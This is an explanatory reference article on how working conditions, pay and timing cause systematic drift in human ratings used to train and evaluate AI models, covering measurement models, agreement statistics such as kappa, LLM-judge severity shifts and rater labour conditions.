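# Working conditions, pay and systematic drift in human ratings of AI outputs

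## What is systematic drift in human labels?

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs. A rater is anyone who judges outputs, for example by picking the better of two answers to the same question, scoring a single answer, or flagging it as harmful. The recorded judgment is a label. Developers use labels to train models and to decide which of two models is better, and both uses assume that a label reflects something about the output.

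A human label often reflects the quality of the output, but it can also depend on the screen the rater was looking at, what the work paid, or how long the rater had been on shift. A condition effect is a difference in labels caused by the circumstances of rating rather than by the outputs. Raters have drifted when their labels change over time although the quality of the outputs has not. The drift is systematic if many raters drift in the same direction. Systematic drift is a worse problem than ordinary carelessness because collecting more labels does not remove it.

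### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating task in enough detail to serve as an example. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA took prompts written by real users and had two different language models answer each one. A rater read the conversation and both responses, picked a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. The scale had no zero, so raters could not call a tie, though they could declare that neither response was valid. Three to five people rated each pair independently, and more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions worked on the full dataset of about 40,000 pairs.

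The researchers then reduced the labels for each pair to one number. They dropped any pair that at least one rater had called invalid, and for the rest they kept the three labels closest to each other. If those three differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair. Otherwise they took the rounded average.

Raters give other kinds of label in other tasks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scores from 1 to 5 for a single response, thumbs up or down, and comparison scales with five or eight points. It notes that developers have reduced even the finer scales to a win or loss before training. Raters often assign category labels along with the comparison. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, raters compare several responses on a five-point scale and also mark problems such as hallucinations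 (made-up content). An automatic system ranks the responses beforehand to guide the raters, so its ranking is part of the conditions under which they work.

Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training raises the number for responses that raters preferred and lowers it for those they rejected. Developers then use the reward model to grade another model's responses, and adjust that model toward higher grades. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), extends the raters' judgments to many answers that no rater read. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what the reward model combines into its one number: helpfulness, tone and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface.

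Labels also directly affect claims about how good a model is. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work tasks, bases its published win rates on comparisons of finished work by experts in the relevant occupation, who did not know whether a person or a model had made each piece. A comparison took over an hour on average, yet the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

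### Why labels differ

Most disagreement of this kind is not drift. Some of it is random error, the variation that appears when the same person judges the same thing twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people recruited online compared AI responses to their own earlier questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 34 of 46 (74%) where they had first called one response much better, and 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above chance. The sample is small, and some people may have had good reasons to change their minds. The figures also show only how often people switched, not whether the switches went in one direction.

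*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a rater in a public dataset of scores for AI responses scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers were looking for large inconsistencies, so the example is not evidence of how common they are. It does show how arbitrary a label can be when the output gives the rater no basis for a preference.

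Raters also have stable tendencies. Some score everything low (severity), some score everything high (leniency), and others consistently prefer a certain kind of output. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much this can matter with a small panel. Three raters judged emotionally coloured text from eight AI systems. On a standard test of the panel's average scores, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. On a test that treated the three raters as a sample of all possible raters, none did. The raters disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed, and all three raters favoured the same system in only five pairs.

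Some of this disagreement is legitimate rather than an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two people who label the remark "You're being ridiculous". One always finds it offensive and the other never does, and each stands by the label on later reflection, so neither has made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues add that two raters may value the same things and still disagree, because one reads "helpful" as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. That calls for better instructions, but asking the same people again would not reveal the problem, since both would answer consistently.

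The remaining kind of shift is caused by working conditions. The NVIDIA data may contain an example. Scale AI managed the raters for the English general, science and programming prompts, and their labels cluster near −2 and +2. A different contractor, Translated, managed the raters for the multilingual prompts, and their labels cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. They also point out that the multilingual prompts came from an older and perhaps easier collection, on which the two responses may have been closer in quality. Because the contractor, the languages and the prompts all changed together, we can't tell from the data which of them caused the difference.

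Researchers can check labels for a sum or a date against the right answer. A poem or a letter of condolence has no right answer, so they can instead test whether something unrelated to the output predicts the label. For example, they can give the same outputs to comparable groups of raters, change only the screen or the pay, and see whether the labels differ. The test assumes, as Ghafouri and colleagues put it, that a genuine preference should hold steady across equivalent ways of asking.

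*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course by survey researchers, presents an experiment that compared five designs of a labelling task. The share of labels for offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% depending on the design, and the share for hate speech from 27% to 34%. We can tell that the design changed the labels without knowing the correct share. The raters were classifying language, not judging AI outputs, so the seven-point differences should not be applied to preference data, but the same method of comparing designs can be used there.

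### A measurement model

Chew and colleagues turn most of these distinctions into a formula, which they adapt from the way psychologists and survey researchers treat errors in test scores and answers. For rater $i$, item $j$ and occasion $t$, the observed label is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Their illustrations come from a task in which raters mark claims as true, false or unverifiable.

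- $\mu_j$ is the true value of the item. For "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" it is "true".
- $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, which can lead any rater astray. "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is false, but a careful person could defend "unverifiable".
- $\rho_i$ is the stable tendency of the rater. Someone without medical knowledge wrongly marks a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and does so again the next time.
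- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational error. A rater who got the Venus claim right on one occasion gets it wrong on another, out of tiredness or distraction.

We can read the sum almost literally when the labels are scores. For categories and choices, it describes an underlying leaning, which a further function turns into the probability of a given label. To account for legitimate disagreement, Chew and colleagues let the true value differ between raters, replacing $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the lasting difference in how rater $i$ understands item $j$.

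They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. When they took the consensus as the truth, errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between raters (0.30), and least between occasions (0.22). When they instead counted as errors only the labels that a rater rejected on seeing them again, errors varied much more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). These sources of variation can therefore be separated in real data, but their estimated sizes depend on what counts as the truth. Because the study used only four raters and a logic task, its figures don't show how large each source is in ratings of AI outputs.

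Fatigue and noisy rooms sit inside $\sigma$ in this model, as something that happens to one rater at one moment. Chew and colleagues list fatigue over time and effects of the task among the things their analysis leaves out. That is fine as long as each rater gets tired at a different hour. It stops being fine when a contractor raises everyone's quota on the same Monday. The model then needs another term, $\gamma_c$, for the effect of a condition $c$ that many raters share. This term is an addition made for this reference and does not come from Chew and colleagues:

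$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt} + \gamma_c$$

Now let $n$ raters label the same item under the same condition, and take the average:

$$\bar{Y}_j = \mu_j + \beta_j + \gamma_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\rho_i + \sigma_{ijt})$$

If the raters' own errors are independent and centred on zero, the last part shrinks as $n$ grows, with a typical size of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the spread of a single rater's errors. $\gamma_c$ does not shrink. For example, if an answer deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale, its difficulty adds no error, single raters err by about one point, and hurrying lowers everybody's score by 0.4, then the average will be 4.6, give or take 0.5 with four raters and 0.1 with a hundred. The larger panel's average comes close to ruling out the correct score. A shift like this, which moves many raters' scores in the same direction and so survives averaging,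 is a shared bias. High agreement between raters would not expose it either, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the same warning about labelling errors in general.

Averaging does not remove the difficulty term either, but that term depends on the item and stays the same under any working conditions. This is why the test with two groups works. For the same items, subtracting the average under one condition from the average under another cancels both $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ and leaves the difference between the two values of $\gamma$. That difference does not show which condition gave the truer labels, and there may be no neutral condition to compare with.

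Individual errors may not centre on zero either. In a dataset where people scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. One possible reason is that careless scores land all over the scale, which pulls the average for very harmful material down toward the middle.

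If a bad day makes a rater equally harsh on everything, scores fall, but the rater still prefers the same response when comparing two. Working conditions bias a comparison only when they make raters favour something on which the two responses differ, such as length, position on the screen or warmth. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under lasting strain come to prefer responses that comfort and validate straight away. If a fifth of all labels come from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of picking the comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that response rises by 3 percentage points, however many raters take part. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk invented these figures for illustration, and they say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who rate AI outputs.

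Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this shift from the loss of precision that occurs when colleagues' labels resemble each other. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels hold about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Spreading the work over more, smaller groups would recover much of that precision, but the shift would still be 3 points if the strain were equally common in all of them.

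### Constant effects and drift

A labelling screen that stays the same throughout a project has a constant effect on the labels. This effect can't be detected from the project's own records because it is present in every label. Scores from the first week remain comparable with scores from the last, but comparisons with scores from a project that used a different screen are unreliable.

Drift makes comparisons within a project unreliable. Fatigue would build up over a session and ease after a rest. It becomes a shared bias only if raters keep similar hours or tire at similar points in the work. A mid-project pay cut would look more like a sudden change on the same date for everyone it affected.

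Drift can also improve labels. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the contractor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks serve partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early labels than of the later ones. Raters who have learned the guidelines will label differently than they did in the first week, and presumably better. The outputs also change, because developers prefer to collect labels on responses from their current models. If average scores rise between the second week and the fifth, the model may have improved or the raters may have grown more lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

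## Why can raters agree with one another while their labels shift?

The usual check on human labels is to give the same items to two or more raters and count how often their labels match. Frequent matches suggest the raters understand the instructions the same way, but they are weak evidence about drift, because raters who all become more lenient can still match as often as before.

### Correcting for chance

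The percentage of items on which two raters match overstates their agreement, because raters who label at random also match some of the time. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who labeled at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of the utterances, so a pair who match on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

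Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters match, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match and 0 when they match as often as expected by chance. We calculate $A_e$ by taking each rater's acceptance rate as given. If one rater accepts a share $p_1$ of outputs and the other a share $p_2$, $A_e$ is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

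Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It estimates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and researchers can count a 5 against a 1 as a worse disagreement than a 5 against a 4. Randolph's kappa keeps Cohen's formula but assumes that a person labelling at random would use every label equally often, so chance agreement is one half with two labels and one fifth with five. Artstein and Poesio object to the two-rater form of Randolph's kappa because researchers can raise it just by adding labels that nobody uses.

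The correction for chance agreement can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examines 21 AI models as judges of chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced matches on roughly 70% of that judge's items.

Many researchers treat a kappa above 0.8 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable. Artstein and Poesio trace this convention to Krippendorff's work on coding texts, and they say that choosing an adequate level is "little more than a black art".

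### When all raters shift together

Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 AI outputs. Both accept 45, both reject 45, and they split on 10, five each way. They match on 90 outputs. Each accepts 50, so chance agreement is 0.5 and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

A month later they label 100 new outputs of the same quality. Now both accept 60, both reject 30, and they again split on 10, five each way. Each rater accepts 65, chance agreement is $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, and

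$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} = 0.78$$

Both acceptance rates have risen from 50% to 65%, and kappa has changed by 0.02, well within sampling error for 100 items. The last row of the table shows a larger drift of the same kind.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Each rater accepts | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
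| Second month | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Extreme drift | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Kappa falls in the last row, although the raters agree exactly as often as they did at the start. It falls because they now accept 90% of outputs, which raises chance agreement to 0.82. A manager who looked only at kappa might conclude that the raters had become careless, when they had become lenient. If the drift ran the other way, from 90% acceptance to 50%, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.80, and the same manager might conclude that the raters had improved. The example also applies to comparisons of two outputs if we read "accept" as "prefers the longer answer".

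Artstein and Poesio point out that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two witnesses to the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. They recommend testing with more than two raters, which makes it less likely that all of them happen to share an odd reading of the instructions. This helps when odd readings are particular to individual raters, but not when the raters share a bias.

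Agreement also means much less if the raters don't work independently. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's rule that raters in an agreement test must not consult each other or settle their labels by discussion. Raters who talk, or whose pay depends on matching the others, can agree more without judging any better. The NVIDIA researchers' rule of discarding pairs with widely scattered labels also raises agreement in the remaining data, but it leaves any shared bias in place.

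### One figure for several batches

Projects often publish a single agreement figure for all their labels, but that figure can conceal a lot of change over time, as Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. They had three native speakers of Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana, label 3,565 tweets in that language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The three, all students, trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500. The labelling software recorded the time of every label.

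Randolph's kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the scale the researchers used, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The explanation in the last row of the table above can't account for this decline, because the chance term in Randolph's kappa doesn't depend on how often raters use each label. The raters did match less often, and if the calculation counted all five labels, raw agreement between pairs of raters fell from about 94% to 68%.

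Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for the cause in the timestamps. They first measured runs of identical labels from the same rater, since a tired person may start repeating a label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear rise for two of the three raters. They took this as a sign that raters were labelling without much thought. But run length also depends on the mix of labels. If tweets come in random order and a rater calls 60% of them neutral, 20% positive and 20% negative, the average run will be about 1.8 even if the rater reads every tweet carefully. Longer runs could therefore reflect inattention, a drift toward one label, or a batch with more neutral tweets.

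Speed did not explain the decline in agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Raters also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first rater's label and the last rater's label for the same tweet.

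| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of the borderline cases. The data can't establish this, because the time between raters' labels varied with the batch. In the first two batches, raters finished a tweet within a day of each other on average, and in the seventh they were more than 20 days apart. Anything else that changed between March and May could have produced the same results.

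The tweets themselves may have changed. The researchers checked two rough measures of difficulty, tweet length and whether software had ranked Setswana as the tweet's most likely language, and neither was related to agreement. But most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic. A short tweet in clear Setswana can be ironic, so neither measure would detect a batch with more irony.

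The students' other commitments changed as well. The fifth batch coincided with deadlines and tests at the end of the university's first quarter, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that academic pressure made the raters spread their work over more days, which lowered agreement. But the pressure could just as well have lowered agreement directly, by leaving the raters with less attention for each tweet, while also spreading out their work. Comparing short and long time spans within a single batch, or assigning the timing at random, could separate these explanations.

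The raters seem to have moved in step through the 901 tweets on which they agreed almost perfectly. Only 120 tweets have a gap of between one minute and one hour between raters' labels, which is odd for three people working at their own pace. If two of them started together and one took two seconds longer per tweet, they would be a minute apart after 30 tweets, and most of a long session should fall in that range. They may have sat together and waited for one another. They may also have talked, because the software hid each rater's labels from the others but could not prevent conversation in the same room. Alternatively, they may have agreed because they were fresh from training, if these tweets came mostly from the early batches. The study does not establish which explanation is right. Without the 901 tweets, the kappa for the rest of the project would be about 0.68, so the "excellent" rating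 depends on them.

The explanation matters because the researchers recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in live sessions. This would probably raise agreement, but it would also put all raters under the same conditions at the same time, turning some of the situational error $\sigma$ in the measurement model into a shared bias $\gamma_c$. Their advice to report kappa for each batch does not have this drawback.

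Pooling can mislead even more with Cohen's kappa. In the extreme case in the first table, both raters accept 85 of 100 outputs, both reject 5, and kappa is 0.44. If they then both accept 5 and both reject 85 in a second batch of the same quality, kappa is again 0.44. Across the two batches, they both accept 90 of 200 outputs, both reject 90, and disagree on 20. The pooled kappa rises to 0.80 because the drift has balanced the overall mix of labels.

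The Setswana results come from three students judging the sentiment of tweets, so we can't assume that agreement would fall by the same amount in ratings of AI outputs. The decline shows that the raters diverged from one another or became less consistent, but not whether their labels as a whole became more negative or more positive.

### Scores that keep their order but change their level

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a rater takes 100 points off every score, the correlation with any other set of scores stays exactly the same:

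$$\text{corr}(x,\; y - 100) = \text{corr}(x,\; y)$$

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how large the differences in level can be. Twelve AI models from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times. The essays came from a public database that also supplied human scores from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

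The most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe scored them 189 points below it. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, although their average scores were 149 points apart. Averaging a model's three scores made the result more repeatable but no more accurate, as we would expect if all three shared the same error.

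Trained people differed much less than the models on a second collection of English essays, each scored by two trained human raters. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' were spread over 15–33% of it. Comparing a range over 11 models with a gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' were still 8 to 15 times as large. The arithmetic of correlation therefore applies to human raters as much as to models, but the 219-point figure does not.

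The same study provides evidence that agreement statistics do not always miss such shifts. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity would change when a provider replaced a model with a newer version, but agreement with the human scores would stay the same. The study measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Severity shifted by between 19 and 133 points in all five version changes but, contrary to the prediction, agreement also changed in four of them.

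From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, scores dropped by 133 points. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while the correlation rose slightly, from .51 to .53. In the one inconclusive case, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, scores dropped by 71 points but weighted kappa was 0.38 for both versions. This is probably because agreement depends on how far a rater is from the human reference, and the two versions were about equally far from it, with the older one 30 points above and the newer one 40 points below.

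This counter-evidence depends on the study's human scores, which never changed, so a model that moved away from them lost agreement. When a project compares its raters only with each other and they all shift, it has no fixed scores to measure the shift against.

Sunkavalli then tested some remedies in analyses added after the main plan. One was a monitor that scored the same 20 essays with the old and new versions, then tested whether the average difference was zero. This detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4–6% of cases. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays. A monitor based on weighted kappa detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50, but it did not show the direction or size of the shift.

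The other remedy was calibration. Sunkavalli compared a model's scores with human scores on a small set of essays and subtracted the average difference from the model's other scores. The typical error across the models fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the gain came from the first 10 essays. Most of the error remained, because the models also ranked the essays differently from the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on one severe model's scores. Calibration on 100 essays cut that share to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed on the model's scores and failed on their human scores.

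Subtracting the same number from every score fully corrects for a rater's severity only if the rater is equally severe on everything. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were more severe on strong essays than on weak ones, and on one set they were more severe on the weak essays.

All of this was easier because the raters were machines. A developer can run an old model and a new one on the same 20 essays if both are still available. A human rater's judgment in March can't be tested again in June, and if she sees the same essays then, she may remember them. The reference scores were also imperfect, since the Brazilian database gives one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify who gave them. For human raters of AI outputs, the study supports the general approach of re-rating a fixed set of items and looking at the average score, but it doesn't establish how many items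 are needed.

### Why the kind of disagreement matters to a trained model

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used a simulation to show that a given level of agreement does not guarantee a given quality of training data. They generated 3,000 items, each with a true label from a set of five, and then introduced errors like those of a human rater. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items, using the labels with errors. On the other 1,000, they measured its accuracy against both the labels with errors, which are all a real project would have, and the true labels. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1.

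When the errors were random, the network performed well even at low kappas. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship and often gave the right answer where the simulated rater had made a mistake. Its measured accuracy was therefore lower than its true accuracy.

The result reversed when the simulated rater overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and the usual test scored this as correct because the test labels had the same bias. At low kappas, this made the network seem more accurate than it was. The kappa below which this happened depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the true labels. It was about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong and within the range researchers commonly tolerate when it was moderate or strong. When the relationship was weak, the inflation could appear even above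 0.8.

Two datasets with the same kappa can therefore lead to very different models. Random errors make a model's test score lower than its true performance, while systematic errors can make the score too high without any warning to the developer. The simulation used invented data and a simple classifier, not preferences between AI outputs, so its thresholds do not apply to reward models. But the same problem can arise whenever training and test labels contain the same systematic error, which is likely when the same raters produce both under the same conditions.

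Artstein and Poesio accept the result but say agreement still matters, even if a model can learn from noisy labels. They argue that researchers measure agreement to find out whether the labels capture anything real, and that a model can learn a meaningless pattern.

To find systematic disagreement, Reidsma and Carletta suggest setting aside the items on which two raters agree and testing whether their labels are related on the rest. For example, if one rater keeps labelling rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, the same combination of labels will recur among the disagreements. They caution that finding no such pattern proves little. The test also can't work with only two labels, because every disagreement then pairs an "accept" with a "reject". In that case it makes more sense to count how often each rater is the lenient one. Both methods can detect only differences between the raters.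 In the example of the 100 outputs, the disagreements split five each way in both months, so neither rater would appear more lenient.

### Which shifts change an agreement statistic?

Agreement falls when raters shift by different amounts. Suppose only one of the two raters became more lenient in the second month, and accepted 15 more of the outputs that both would previously have rejected. Both would now accept 45 outputs and both would reject 30, while the lenient rater alone would accept 20 and the other alone would accept 5. Kappa would drop from 0.80 to 0.50. The 20-to-5 split would suggest that the raters differed in leniency, but would not show which of them had changed.

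Agreement also falls when raters become less consistent, whether or not their labels lean in any direction. Both causes may have lowered agreement in the Setswana study, and kappa doesn't separate their effects.

Researchers have to compare labels from different times or conditions to detect a shift that all raters share. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) adapts kappa to measure agreement between raters from two separate runs of the same task, which might use different people, a different screen or a different platform. Suppose the two raters had labelled the same 100 outputs in both months, and the 15 extra acceptances were all outputs that both had rejected the first time. Comparing one rater's first-month labels with the other's second-month labels gives a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.80 within the first month and 0.78 within the second. Without a shift, kappa across the months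 would be about as high as it is within them.

*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating a labelling task at intervals and in different settings. It pairs this statistic with a test of stability, the association between the average scores from the two runs. If that association is an ordinary correlation, it will miss any shift that moves every score by the same amount. The difference between the two averages would show such a shift, provided that both runs use the same anchor items (items that raters score again at intervals).

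A constant effect, such as that of a screen that never changes, will still go undetected, because it is present in every run.

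## Who rates AI outputs, and does the workplace change the labels?

How AI companies organise rating work determines which conditions raters share. Raters work in four main settings: open crowd platforms, where almost anyone can sign up and pick tasks; outsourcing firms with offices; marketplaces that match specialists with short projects; and contractors that staff long-running rating work for a single AI developer. The settings overlap, and some people work in several at once.

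Much of the information about working conditions comes from the raters themselves. The most detailed recent source on the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. In the survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they told participants that the results would support worker organisations. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages describe the respondents, not American raters in general. The respondents also included content writers and data collectors. Some of the published figures conflict, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 19% in one place and 23%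 in another.

### Four workplaces

On an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, raters compete for short tasks and earn money only for the work they complete. Krista Pawloski, a Michigan-based worker on the platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that good tasks disappear quickly and that time spent looking for them is unpaid. When well-paid work appeared overnight, she would start at 3 am. She also said that the platform does not explain suspensions. Across all settings, 31% of the survey's respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended.

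Conditions in an outsourcing office can be much more uniform. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports the account of a Kenyan woman, identified as Grace, who worked on Meta's AI systems in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama. Her shift ran from 10 pm to 6 am. She checked in with a biometric scan and worked under both attendance software and a Meta system that, she said, recorded everything from bathroom breaks to productivity. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended the contract. Sama's press release referred to Kenyan employment law and promised support for the workers. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment.

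Expert marketplaces such as Mercor and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers and scientists. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes a Mercor worker with a PhD whose first project ended after about two weeks. In October 2026 the news site Bianet reported a similar account from a communications specialist. Her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. She went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks combined. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project on which raters tried to make an AI model fail. They had two hours per task and earned nothing if the model did not fail, which gave them a reason to count a borderline response as a failure. According to Bianet, Outlier's owner, Scale AI, agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5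 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, invasive screen monitoring and psychological harm, though a settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

Google's raters are the best-documented example of a workforce that a contractor maintains for one developer. The Nation reports that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employs about 1,400 of them and that hundreds of workers lost their jobs in early 2025. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a union complaint to the US labour board. The complaint puts the wider group that rates, labels and trains at around 1,800. The union alleged that GlobalLogic banned discussion of wages in its online social spaces and fired an employee who had raised the subject. Google replied that it audits its suppliers and that the workers are Hitachi's employees. GlobalLogic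 did not immediately comment.

Some of Google's raters work for GlobalLogic through staffing agencies. One told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, that she had five minutes per task, and that her times were closely monitored. Another recalled a meeting at which the manager of Google's rating projects told everyone to get their times down or lose their jobs. If this account is accurate, the whole team came under new pressure on the same day, which could have produced a shared bias.

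Reports of pay vary as much in reliability as in the amounts they give. UCLA Anderson Review repeats an estimate of Mechanical Turk pay from a letter. The Alphabet Workers Union published a pay survey that GlobalLogic's raters ran themselves. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency story in Dawn, combines advertised rates with workers' accounts.

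| Work | Reported pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | $1.77 an hour (median) | Estimate repeated by UCLA Anderson Review |
| Five platforms, from Colombia | 5–25 cents a task | One worker, in Dawn |
| Sama, Nairobi | About $230 a month before tax | One worker, in Arends |
| US data workers, 28 vendors | $15 an hour (median) | Survey of 160, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic generalist raters, not promoted | $16.00–19.57 an hour | Employee-run survey, Alphabet Workers Union |
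| GlobalLogic "super raters" | $20–30 an hour | The same survey |
| Outlier, experts | $30–50 an hour | Advertised rates, in Dawn |
| Mercor | $55 an hour | One worker, in Vermes |

If Grace worked 22 shifts a month, she earned about $1.30 an hour. Hourly rates also overstate earnings when raters wait for tasks without pay. Two-thirds of the union survey's respondents waited at least three hours a week, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A rater who earned the median wage for the median 29 paid hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would average $11.76 an hour across all 37 hours.

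An AFP story reports that Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Workers paid at that rate can't be earning the minimum wage, although Scale AI told AFP for the same story that it pays at least that much wherever it operates.

### Comparing labels from different workplaces

These sources describe working conditions but do not compare labels. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short for accurate work. This is the raters' own opinion of their accuracy. Even if they are right, the errors in rushed labels might be random rather than systematic.

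The time allowance could affect the data by changing who rates which outputs, even if it doesn't change anyone's judgment. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the allowance was too short. The labels for long outputs would then come mainly from people willing to hurry or work unpaid, who may judge differently from the rest.

If raters in workplaces A and B label the same items, the measurement model from the first section puts the difference between their average scores at roughly

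$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B \approx (\gamma_A - \gamma_B) + (\bar{\rho}_A - \bar{\rho}_B)$$

The $\gamma$ terms are the effects of the workplaces, and the $\bar{\rho}$ terms are the average tendencies of the people who work in them. Suppose one kind of person calls 40% of a set of tweets offensive and another kind calls 60% of them offensive. A panel at one workplace with six of each would average 50%, and a panel at another with nine of the first kind and three of the second would average 45%. The five-point gap would look like a workplace effect even if the two workplaces were identical.

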